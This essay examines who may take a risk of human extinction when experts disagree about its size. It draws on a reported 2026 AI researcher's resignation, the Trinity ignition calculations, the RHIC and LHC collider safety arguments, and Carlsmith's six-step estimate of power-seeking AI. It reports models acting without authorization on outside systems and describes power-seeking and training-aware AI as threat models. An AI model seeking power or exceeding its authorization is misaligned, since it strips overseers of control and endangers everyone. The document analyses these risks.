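# Who May Take a Risk of Human Extinction When Experts Disagree About Its Size

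## What is in dispute: the size of the risk, its acceptability and the right to take it

Some technologies might kill every human being, and usually a few people decide whether to go ahead with them. Physicists faced such a decision before the first nuclear test in 1945, when some of them wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists later had to answer fears that particle colliders might destroy the Earth, and biologists in the 1970s worried that splicing genes between organisms (recombinant DNA) might start epidemics. Advanced artificial intelligence now draws the most attention of these cases, and it reached a very wide public in September 2026.

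Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned on 8 September. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives", and that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them), publicly agreed with Coxon. His personal estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade was more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) and was "not clearly on track" to have one. NDTV's *AI could kill us all by decade end* reported that Hubinger thinks the risk from present models is low but fears what may come once AI systems improve their own successors.

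Development continued, and *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, although both had taken steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without authorization on outside computer systems. Within days Coxon's thread had more than 170 million views, according to the mathematician Klainerman (2026) in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) summed up the public reaction as a question about why anyone would race toward a technology that its own builders believe could destroy everyone.

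### Three separate questions

A year earlier, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) had used the example of a taxi ride to analyse this problem. The taxi reaches a bridge that has begun to lift for a ship. The driver asks the passengers whether to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, deciding whether to release a new model, and finds three differences. The passengers know the probability of a crash, while nobody has a reliable probability for the AI model. The jump would risk four lives to save five minutes, while the model might do a great deal of good but would put eight billion lives at risk. And the driver asks permission, whereas Altman has asked almost nobody. Häggström argues that all three differences oblige Altman to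 show more restraint than the driver.

These differences involve three questions: how likely extinction is, what chance of it would be worth taking for the benefit on offer, and who is entitled to decide. Coxon's thread touches on all three. The claim that AI "could kill us all" is about likelihood, though it gives no number. He sets a standard for taking the risk when he writes that hurrying through the alignment problem "should require extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available". His remark that such a gamble "should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (an office messaging service) is about who is entitled to decide, and it would apply even if the gamble were a good one.

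People who agree on one of these questions often disagree on another. The computer scientist Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, does not believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own and threaten human existence. But he still wants the companies to stop developing the most dangerous kind of agent, and suggests that Congress step in. He thinks such agents could do great harm short of extinction and that the companies disregard public safety. Hubinger has a high estimate of the risk of extinction, yet he works at Anthropic, which he believes "is trying its best".

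*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, separates the likelihood of a risk from its acceptability in a different way. It notes that many experts think the chance of extinction from AI is around 10%, and asks how governments should respond if it is "only" that. To decide, a government needs a view on what it would lose by holding back, as well as an estimate of the risk. The proposal lists some drawbacks of its own treaty: the loss of beneficial uses of AI, the loss of the United States' technological lead, and losses for industry and financial markets.

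### What an estimate of extinction refers to

Much of the apparent disagreement about likelihood comes from people estimating the probability of different events. *Extinction risk* is the probability that an event or technology leaves no human alive. An *existential catastrophe* includes extinction, but also a permanent collapse of civilization or a permanent loss of human control over the future, so it is at least as probable as extinction.

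Hubinger wrote of AI killing "all humans", which is extinction. Samuel Marks, a colleague who also backed Coxon, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could cover much more than either. A person could therefore consistently accept both Hubinger's 10% and Amodei's 25%. Surveys can also combine extinction with other outcomes. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) describes one of the largest surveys of AI researchers, which asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". An answer of 10% might mean mostly death or mostly subjection. Interconnects' *One resignation turned the embers*, a newsletter essay critical of the warnings, complains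 that people in AI safety speak of existential risk "when they mean very different things". In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) states at the outset that he means only extinction by AI.

An estimate should also state the period it covers and any condition it assumes. Saying the risk is more than 10% within a decade is a much stronger claim than saying it is more than 10% ever. The probability of extinction if someone builds superintelligence also differs from the overall probability, which accounts for the chance that nobody builds it.

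The numbers are *credences*, which are people's degrees of belief in a claim, stated as probabilities from 0 to 1. Journalists often call such figures odds, but forecasters and statisticians define the *odds* of an event as the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. A credence of 10% therefore corresponds to odds of 1 to 9, and a credence of 90% to odds of 9 to 1. For very small probabilities, the two measures are nearly equal. Some methods of combining several people's estimates use odds.

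### Why past frequencies cannot check the estimate

An estimate of the chance of human extinction cannot be checked against how often extinction happens. An insurer who puts the yearly chance of a house fire at one in a thousand can count the fires in a hundred thousand houses, and a weather forecaster who announces a 10% chance of rain on many days can check whether it rained on about a tenth of them. Human extinction has never happened, and nobody would be left to record it. Every generation that looks back will find that humanity has survived so far, however unlikely its survival was, so a long record of survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The record is weaker still as evidence about a new technology, because it comes from a time before that technology existed.

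Waiting for the outcome would do little to settle the disagreement. Suppose an observer finds Hubinger and a sceptic equally believable, and Hubinger puts the risk over the decade at exactly 10% while the sceptic puts it at practically zero. If humanity survives the decade, the observer should raise the probability of the sceptic's view only from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 53%, because Hubinger also thought survival 90% likely. If humanity does not survive, no observer will be left to draw a conclusion. The same was true of the nuclear test of 1945. The atmosphere did not ignite, and physicists now know that it could not have. But as Häggström points out, the people in charge did not know that, and the good result does not show that they had good enough grounds for going ahead.

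No safe experiment can definitively establish whether an AI system will kill everyone, as *Facing AI extinction* (2023) points out, which leaves forecasters to reason by analogy. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) looked at what happened to other species when a newly capable one arose. The cases included large animals that died out soon after humans arrived and island birds that died out after invasive mammals arrived. The share of species lost ranged from 0 to 67% depending on the cases, with a weighted average of 6.69%. These figures give forecasters a starting point, but they cannot establish whether AI resembles a new predator on an island, which is what most of the disagreement is about.

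The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* rightly stresses that Hubinger gave a personal estimate rather than a company forecast, and that subjective probabilities of unprecedented events are not measurements. But such probabilities need not be arbitrary. Evidence can bear on the steps that would lead to the event, such as whether AI systems can greatly speed up AI research or whether they resist being shut down. Forecasters can also build a track record on shorter-term questions whose answers become known.

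Axios observes that people inside an AI laboratory can use a 10% estimate as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while people outside hear a safety alarm, as they would if Boeing's head of safety said the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. This difference in meaning matters less to the decision about whether to take the risk than it may seem to, because a passenger who learns that the 10% reflects the engineers' ignorance rather than a known defect has no better reason to board.

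### Expected deaths and three ways of being less cautious

To get from a probability to a judgment about whether a risk is worth taking, people often begin with *expected value*: they multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Häggström applies this to a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive:

8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000 expected deaths.

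On this measure, a risk that sounds negligible is thus as bad as the certain death of everyone in a small town. Gowers uses the same reasoning to estimate the benefit of reducing the risk. If mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, he calculates, the expected number of lives saved would exceed eight million. He joined the advisory panel of a new institute for AI safety while openly unsure how worried he ought to be. That is consistent with counting expected lives, since even a small credence in extinction then justifies some effort to prevent it.

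The sum leaves out everyone who would otherwise be born later, and it equates a certain loss of 8,000 people with a tiny chance of losing everyone, which many people would not accept. Häggström himself gives the 8,000 deaths "very serious weight" but declines to forbid the risk on that ground alone, because philosophers still dispute whether one may multiply very small probabilities by very large losses. In any case, a decision-maker needs a *risk tolerance*, the highest probability of catastrophe that he or she would accept for a given benefit. Someone who reasons only about the common good goes ahead when their credence in catastrophe is below this tolerance and otherwise refuses.

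Suppose most people would refuse a project because they put its extinction risk at 5% and would accept no more than 1%. The few who would go ahead are the *less cautious minority*. One of them may also accept no more than 1% but put the risk at only 0.5%. Another may agree that the risk is 5% but be willing to accept 10%. A third may agree with the majority on both figures but go ahead because they stand to become very rich. Their outward behavior is the same, but quite different things might stop each of them.

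When people accept the risk because they estimate it to be low, the dispute is about facts. Klainerman holds that existing systems do not come close to demonstrating a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. The Interconnects essay, which treats the probability of complete extinction as too low to be worth discussing, argues that believers in rapid self-improvement understate the human bottlenecks in building models. Evidence about how much of AI research AI can take over should raise or lower such estimates, but arguments about how bad extinction would be should not, since people who hold these estimates may think it as bad as Hubinger does.

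If someone tolerates a high risk, better evidence changes the decision only if it moves the estimate across that person's limit. The dispute is then about values: how bad extinction would be, how good the benefit would be, and whether the people who would benefit are the same people who would bear the risk. It also quickly raises the question of who is entitled to take the risk, because one person's willingness to accept a 10% chance of their own death does not show that others must accept it too.

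Risks taken for private gain require a different response. *Facing AI extinction* suggests that many people might deploy a system with a 99% chance of making them phenomenally rich and powerful, even if it had a 1% chance of escaping their control and killing everyone. The developer would keep the gains from a risk imposed on eight billion people. Data and moral argument may not change the developer's decision, so others would have to change what the developer stands to gain or give the decision to someone else. Lawsuits are the usual remedy for reckless business, but no court would remain to hear one after extinction.

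Interests can distort what people report about a risk, as well as what they do about it, in either direction. A developer who holds shares may understate the danger. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that critics of Anthropic and OpenAI suspect the companies of exaggerating it to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would favor them. Coxon responded by pointing out that he had left after four months, two months before his Anthropic equity would have vested. That removes one motive to exaggerate, although Axios' *Scoop* (2026) notes that he still holds equity in OpenAI.

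Fear of rivals, which Coxon blames for Anthropic's conduct, fits none of the three cases neatly. Someone who is sure that a less careful competitor will soon build the same system may believe that building it first adds little risk, or even removes some. For them, the relevant estimate is the difference between the risk if they proceed and the risk if they abstain, which can be far smaller than the total risk and far easier to misjudge in a way that suits them. Coxon said it "sometimes feels like there's maybe excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China.

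Marks, speaking in a personal capacity, says that the more senior an AI company's employees are, the more they worry about the danger, and that the companies build anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. This is one insider's impression, but if it is accurate, the companies are not continuing because they think the total risk is low, and more evidence that the danger is real would not by itself stop them.

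### From an estimate to a decision

Deciding whether to take such a risk starts with estimating its size, by calculation where the physics allows it and otherwise by asking experts and forecasters, whose answers about AI differ widely. People then have to find out why the estimates differ, judge whose should count for more, and either combine them into one figure or explain why they will not. Only then can they compare the figure with the risk they would accept for the benefit. Even a careful comparison may not determine what happens. When any one of several well-meaning actors can start a harmful project alone, such projects tend to go ahead too often, which philosophers call the *unilateralist's curse*. Competition and private gain can also lead actors to go ahead. People must also settle whether anyone may expose others to the risk without their agreement, and whether a veto, a vote or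 a body of experts should decide on their behalf.

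## Estimates calculated from physics, and the chance that the calculation is wrong

Physicists have had to ask more than once whether one of their experiments might destroy the Earth. For the first nuclear explosion and for particle colliders, they could answer largely from well-tested laws of nature, so these cases show how far calculation can go in estimating a risk of extinction. The answers were very reassuring, and much of the later dispute is about how far to trust such answers.

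### Igniting the atmosphere

Early in the American wartime bomb project, the physicist Edward Teller worried that a fission explosion might heat air enough for its nitrogen nuclei to fuse. Fusion would release more heat, the neighboring air would fuse too, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts how Teller took the problem to colleagues, including Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division.

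Such a fire dies out if the heated region loses energy faster than fusion supplies it. Fusing nuclei release energy, but they pass much of it to electrons in collisions. The electrons radiate it away, and because air is transparent to this radiation, the energy escapes instead of keeping the air hot.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out this calculation in the Los Alamos report LA-602, choosing the most dangerous assumption wherever they lacked data. Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei fuse, so in their most pessimistic version they assumed the nuclei react practically every time they touch. Even then, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, to a low single-digit factor at roughly a hundred billion degrees. But according to the report's summary, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear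 Weapon* reprints, only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could produce such temperatures. If one did, the electrons would lose still more energy by scattering light.

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" concluded that it was "unreasonable to expect" nitrogen fusion to spread, and that unlimited spread was even less likely. It left a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way than its model allowed. It also called further work highly desirable, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. The report organized earlier calculations and dates from 1946, a year after the test. The people who went ahead in 1945 therefore relied on those earlier calculations and on the theorists' confidence in them.

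Very few people made that choice. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Arthur Compton, who led the early research, and Robert Oppenheimer, who went on to direct Los Alamos, feared that Germany would get the bomb first and decided to continue the work while studying the danger. By July 1945, Oppenheimer and General Leslie Groves, the project's military commander, were in charge of the test, code-named Trinity, and secrecy kept anyone outside the project from reviewing the physics. In an interview reproduced in Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, Bethe says he was completely certain the air would not ignite and worried only that the bomb's initiator, which he had helped design, might fail. James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, was less sure. When the flash lasted longer than he expected, he immediately thought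 the atmosphere had caught fire.

### The "three in a million"

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in *The American Weekly*. By her account, he had decided to stop the project if the chance of global catastrophe was greater than three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. The physicist H.C. Dudley later repeated the story, and Bethe replied that ignition was impossible. Some retellings, including Horgan's, give the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

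In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the physicist Adrian Kent could not see how any meaningful calculation would yield Compton's figure. LA-602 compares energy gains with energy losses and shows that the losses are greater, but it contains no probability of catastrophe, nor anything from which to derive one. When Kent asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe replied that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

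Kent nevertheless thinks Compton probably said it, because Compton never corrected Buck's article, even though it portrayed him as gambling with the future of humanity. If he did say it, the number is poor evidence about the physics but better evidence of how much risk Compton would accept, which seems to have been at most about three in a million. It also shows that when a calculation gives no probability, someone who needs one to make a decision may supply their own.

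### The feared mechanisms at RHIC

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory was built to smash gold nuclei together. Shortly before it was due to start in 1999, *Scientific American* published a letter from a reader worried that it might create black holes, with a reply by the physicist Frank Wilczek. He did not think black holes were a credible danger, but he mentioned another possibility, the strangelet. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts that his comments set off a surge of press inquiries. Brookhaven's director then asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the dangers.

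The revised version of *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, considered three mechanisms. It dismissed black holes because gravity in the collisions would be more than twenty powers of ten too weak to form one. Another fear was that empty space might not be in its lowest energy state. A violent enough collision could then tip it into a lower one, and the change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. To estimate this risk, the review used cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been colliding with one another and with stars and planets for billions of years. About 10⁴⁷ collisions of iron nuclei comparable to RHIC's have happened in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached the Earth by now. RHIC would add 2 × 10¹¹ over ten years. If none of the natural collisions triggered the change, the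 chance that RHIC would do so is below about 2 × 10⁻³⁶, or 2 × 10⁻²⁶ if only nuclei as heavy as gold count.

Most of the report was about strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that contain strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei. If a strangelet were stable and negatively charged, it would attract a nucleus, absorb it, capture electrons until its charge was negative again, and repeat this until it had consumed the planet. For that to happen, strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last long enough to come to rest, they would have to carry negative charge, and the collider would have to produce one. The panel thought each condition was unlikely, especially the last two. A strangelet is cold and fragile, so it would be unlikely to form in such a hot collision.

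### From the Moon to a probability

The panel checked this theory against the Moon, which has no atmosphere to protect it from cosmic rays. Iron nuclei in cosmic rays have struck iron on its surface about 10²⁸ times in five billion years without turning the Moon into strange matter. But a strangelet formed there would be moving fast and would probably break up before it came to rest, whereas one formed at RHIC might be slow. The panel therefore discounted the lunar collisions by a factor of a million, which left the equivalent of 10²² safe trials. The chance of disaster per collision should then be at most about 1 in 10²², and multiplying by RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions gives a total risk below 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

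This bound depends on the assumptions that iron behaves like gold and that collisions at the lower energies of an older Brookhaven accelerator are a fair guide to collisions at RHIC. Without those assumptions, there are fewer natural trials to count, and the bound weakens or disappears.

A second team, at CERN, considered an even worse case. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) supposed that collisions produce strangelets only at rest relative to the collision's center. Every strangelet formed on the Moon would fly off at nearly the speed of light and shatter, so the Moon's survival would not be evidence of safety. The team therefore considered rare head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space, which could leave slow strangelets behind. Newly forming stars would sweep these up and later explode, and astronomers would see more supernovae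 than they do. The team used the supernova rate to derive a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ on the risk from ten years of RHIC, and a weaker bound in case a strangelet consumed the Earth only slowly.

The last column of the table multiplies each bound by the six billion people then alive, as Kent did in his criticism.

| Evidence and assumption | Upper bound on the risk, ten years of RHIC | Expected deaths if the risk equaled the bound |
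|---|---|---|
| Moon, iron striking iron, older accelerator's energy | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Moon, gold-like nuclei striking iron, older accelerator's energy | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Moon, iron striking iron, RHIC's energy | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |
| Moon, gold-like nuclei striking iron, RHIC's energy | no useful bound | no useful figure |
| Supernovae, rapid destruction of the Earth | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| Supernovae, slow destruction of the Earth | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |

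### Kent's criticism and the assessors' replies

These figures are upper bounds rather than estimates, and Kent stresses that all of them are consistent with a true risk of zero, which is what the accepted theory implies. But both teams at first presented the bounds as sufficient reassurance on their own. Kent argues that if the bounds are used this way, one has to ask whether the experiment would be acceptable if the risk were as high as the bound. The main supernova bound allows up to 120 expected deaths, and he doubts that any government would have authorized RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

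Kent also found plain mistakes. Dar and colleagues had written that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". At the risk their bound allows, about 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year, the chance of destroying the Earth over that period would be about 63%. The first version of the Brookhaven panel's report had said that bounds as weak as 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent later guessed at how the panel came to say this. If a disaster at RHIC were nearly certain, the Moon would have been exposed to 10,000 or more dangerous strangelets and would almost certainly have been destroyed. But if the chance of disaster at RHIC were 1 in 10,000, the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon would be about one, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving. The Moon's survival is therefore strong evidence against a near-certain disaster, but it doesn't rule out a 1 in 10,000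 risk, which would still be unacceptable.

Kent's other objection, in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), is that we can be no more confident in a bound of one in a billion than in each premise behind it. He lists several ways the premises could fail. Perhaps only collisions between gold nuclei produce dangerous strangelets. The strangelets might last long enough to do harm in a laboratory but decay long before a star swept them up. Or absorbing hydrogen in space might make them harmless, while absorbing heavier nuclei on Earth would not. Neither team had said how unlikely such failures were.

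In its revised report, the Brookhaven panel of Jaffe and colleagues kept its conclusion but removed the reassuring descriptions, declined to say what risk would be acceptable, and conceded that special assumptions about strangelets could make every empirical bound useless. The panel objected to pursuing worst-case assumptions without limit, because "arbitrarily poor physics assumptions" can defeat any bound. It added that a loophole in the Moon argument does not make dangerous strangelets more likely. De Rújula told *New Scientist* that multiplying the bound by the world's population was "absurd".

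De Rújula's reply is weak, since the multiplication shows only what the bound does not rule out. The panel's answer is much better, but it makes the case for safety depend on theoretical judgment again instead of the measured bounds, and no number is available for that judgment. Kent complains that the public and the US government had heard the earlier case for safety. As far as he knew, Brookhaven never sought new authorization based on the revised case, and in 2003 its website still linked to the original.

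### The Large Hadron Collider

CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) raised similar fears in 2008, mostly about black holes. A 2003 safety report had found no danger, and CERN's management asked five physicists to update it. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), Ellis, Giudice and colleagues estimated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays of at least LHC energy have struck the Earth since it formed, equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC programs. For all the stars in the visible universe, the equivalent is about 10³¹ programs. The group also used results from RHIC. Particles there had emerged with velocities at least as widely spread as the Moon argument assumed, and copper nuclei, which are close to iron, had behaved much like gold. Both findings strengthened the earlier case for RHIC's safety, but they came after the decision to run it.

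Ordinary gravity is far too weak for the LHC to make black holes, but some theories with extra dimensions of space allow it. Physicists expected any such hole to evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, which has broad theoretical support although nobody has directly observed it. *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) considers what would happen if the holes did not evaporate. Most would start with an electric charge. Cosmic rays would already have made the same kind of holes, and the Earth and the Sun would have stopped the charged ones without any visible harm. Dangerous holes would therefore have to be neutral as well as stable. That combination is odd, because the process that would neutralize the holes depends on much the same physics as the evaporation that is assumed to fail.

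If the Large Hadron Collider made a stable, neutral microscopic black hole, the hole's growth rate would depend on the distance below which extra dimensions strengthen gravity. If that distance is under about 20 nanometers, the hole would do no harm within the remaining life of the solar system. If it is over about 1.5 nanometers, cosmic rays would have produced black holes that destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, yet astronomers see such stars that are a billion years old or more. The two ranges overlap, so no dangerous case remains. A more powerful collider needs a new calculation, and *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) begins one for a proposed machine about seven times as energetic.

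Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever" and published no probability. But *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned a probability of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford.

### The chance that the argument fails

Nobody can be as sure of a long physical argument as a figure like 10⁻⁴⁰ suggests. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, expressed this in a formula. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the safety argument is sound. The catastrophe can happen either while the argument is sound or while it is not, so its probability is the sum of those two cases. The probability of each case is the probability of being in it, multiplied by the probability of catastrophe given that one is:

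P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The expression P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true, and that is all a safety report can supply. Suppose a report gives it as one in a billion. Suppose also that such arguments fail once in a thousand times, and that if this one fails, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. Then:

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

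The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. If the report had given 10⁻⁴⁰, the total would still be about one in a million. Correcting for possible error nearly always raises a very small estimate, because almost any alternative is larger. A correction of this size would make practically no difference to an estimate of 10%.

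### Where the two extra inputs could come from

Ord and colleagues estimate the chance that an argument fails by dividing it into its theory, model and calculations, any of which can go wrong. Lord Kelvin's nineteenth-century estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the relevant theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because two pieces of software used different units.

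Retractions of scientific papers offer one way to estimate how often scientific arguments are wrong. One analysis of biomedical papers estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if all journals faced the scrutiny that the leading ones do. Studies of hospital drug charts suggest that staff get about 1 to 2% of doses wrong, even with lives at stake. The supernova argument for RHIC's safety takes around 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error per step would give about a 0.3% chance that at least one step is wrong.

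These rates make one in a thousand look reasonable, even generous, for a single paper, but they don't apply exactly to the collider arguments. Several teams checked those arguments, and physics may have fewer errors than medicine. More importantly, an argument can contain a mistake and still reach the right conclusion. Kent's article overstated the Brookhaven panel's most conservative bound by a factor of two until he corrected it in 2015, but his argument did not depend on that figure. Some of the cosmic-ray reasoning had a more serious flaw, because it did not account for the fact that survivors always find their own planet intact. Tegmark and Bostrom tried to repair this in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, when RHIC had been running for five years. They argued that if such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early. Since the Earth formed rather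 late, they derived a risk below 10⁻¹² per year. Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that their inference contained a fundamental error. Neither the original flaw nor the disputed repair gave any positive reason to think RHIC was dangerous.

The remaining input, the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, is much harder to know. Ord and colleagues admit that "we really have very little idea" of its value for the LHC, yet the result depends almost entirely on it. If the failure rate is one in a thousand, setting this input at one in a thousand gives a total risk of about one in a million, while setting it at one in a billion leaves the report's figure of one in a billion almost unchanged. Past cases can't show which value is closer to the truth, because no failed safety argument has been followed by such a catastrophe.

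If the Moon argument failed, a strangelet disaster would still require stable strange matter, negative charge and an unlikely way of producing it, and theory counts against each of these. That supports a low estimate but not a precise one, because the same gap in understanding could undermine several of those judgments together. The formula therefore does not show that the LHC carried a risk of one in a million, but it does imply that anyone who offers a figure far below the failure rate of arguments should justify both their estimate of the chance that the argument is wrong and their estimate of the chance of disaster if it is. Ord and colleagues held that the 2008 safety report had not done this and should not be the final word.

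Several arguments together can be more reliable than one. If two arguments each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, and their failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be one in a million. Giddings and Mangano combine several arguments, but these share some physics, so multiplying their failure rates would overstate the gain in reliability.

### Assessors with a stake

Brookhaven's director chose the panel that judged RHIC, and four of the five people who wrote the 2008 LHC review worked at CERN. This does not make their physics wrong, and anyone with the training can check it. But no reader can check everything, and people who hope for a particular answer tend to stop looking for errors once they get it. Kent warns against assuming that every interesting experiment must go ahead and using risk analysis only to justify that conclusion. If a panel would have declared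 the machine safe whatever it found, its verdict adds no evidence beyond the arguments it gives. In the formula, a panel's stake in the answer raises the chance that its argument is unsound, but nobody can use retraction rates to estimate by how much.

The people who judged the risk did not all have the same interests. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* observes that CERN could have gained from a delay at RHIC, yet its theorists found RHIC safe. That counts in their favor, but CERN was also planning heavy-ion collisions and would hardly have welcomed a finding that they were dangerous. Opponents of a project can be just as attached to their conclusion, and they are not always outsiders. Kent, for example, thanks CERN for financial support during his work.

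It is hard to exclude everyone with an interest, mainly because the people who understand a new collider well enough to find a subtle error are often those who want to use it. Kent recommends having one team make the case for safety and another attack it, as do Ord and colleagues. Kent also recommends involving experts without a stake well before the experiment, and deciding beforehand how small the risk must be. For RHIC, much of the searching criticism came from one physicist acting on his own initiative, and the collider started up while he was still raising objections.

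## Estimates collected from experts and forecasters

No physical theory gives the chance that advanced AI will kill everyone. The physicists who assessed RHIC could list the conditions for a strangelet disaster and check several against known laws and the survival of the Moon. Nobody has comparable laws for how a future AI system will behave, or for how companies and governments will respond to it. People have therefore estimated the chance of extinction either by breaking the event into steps and multiplying the probabilities of the steps, or by asking many people how probable the whole event is.

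### Multiplying the steps of an argument

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, gives a much-discussed estimate of one particular danger. Power is useful for almost any goal, so a capable AI system with goals its makers did not intend may try to gain power over people, and enough of this could leave humanity permanently without control. Carlsmith divides this scenario into six steps, all of which must happen by 2070, estimates the probability of each assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies the probabilities together.

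| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks such as research and strategy, make plans, and understand how power works | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
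| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| The power-seeking grows until practically all humans are permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Both figures are for existential catastrophe, so his probability of extinction by this route may be much lower.

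Small changes in the probability of each step can change the product a lot. Adding ten percentage points to every step (capping the last at 100%) raises the product to 12.7%, and subtracting ten points lowers it to 1.6%. Carlsmith's own low and high values gave results from about 1% to about 40%. He also admits that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

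The method can also make the estimate too low. To estimate the fifth step, a person has to imagine a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, despite everyone's efforts to prevent it. Someone who instead pictures today's world, where such a disaster still seems far-fetched, will choose too low a number. Splitting the argument into more steps can also lower the estimate, because people hesitate to call anything nearly certain. If they never go above 90% for any step, an argument with five steps can reach at most 59%, and the same argument split into twenty steps at most 12%.

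Multiplying the steps' probabilities also leaves out catastrophes that could happen even if one of the steps fails, just as a collider safety report leaves out disasters that could happen if its argument is wrong. Carlsmith therefore treats his product as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. He does not count other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power.

Using fewer steps does not solve the problem, because conditions that are explicit in a long argument can be left unstated in a short one. Carlsmith tried a three-step version with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and got 4.6%. He also rewrote the argument as a list of ways humanity could stay safe, and estimated about a 95% chance of safety. He acknowledges that these checks are weak, because he already knew the six-step result.

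The method is useful because it shows where people disagree. A reader who thinks progress since 2021 has made the first step certain, but accepts Carlsmith's other numbers, gets 7.9%. A reader who thinks companies will easily build systems that do not seek power can change the third step from 40% to 5% and get less than 1%. Researchers can also look for evidence about a single step. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises as narrower claims so that researchers can examine the evidence for each. One such claim is that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use.

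### The tournament of 2022

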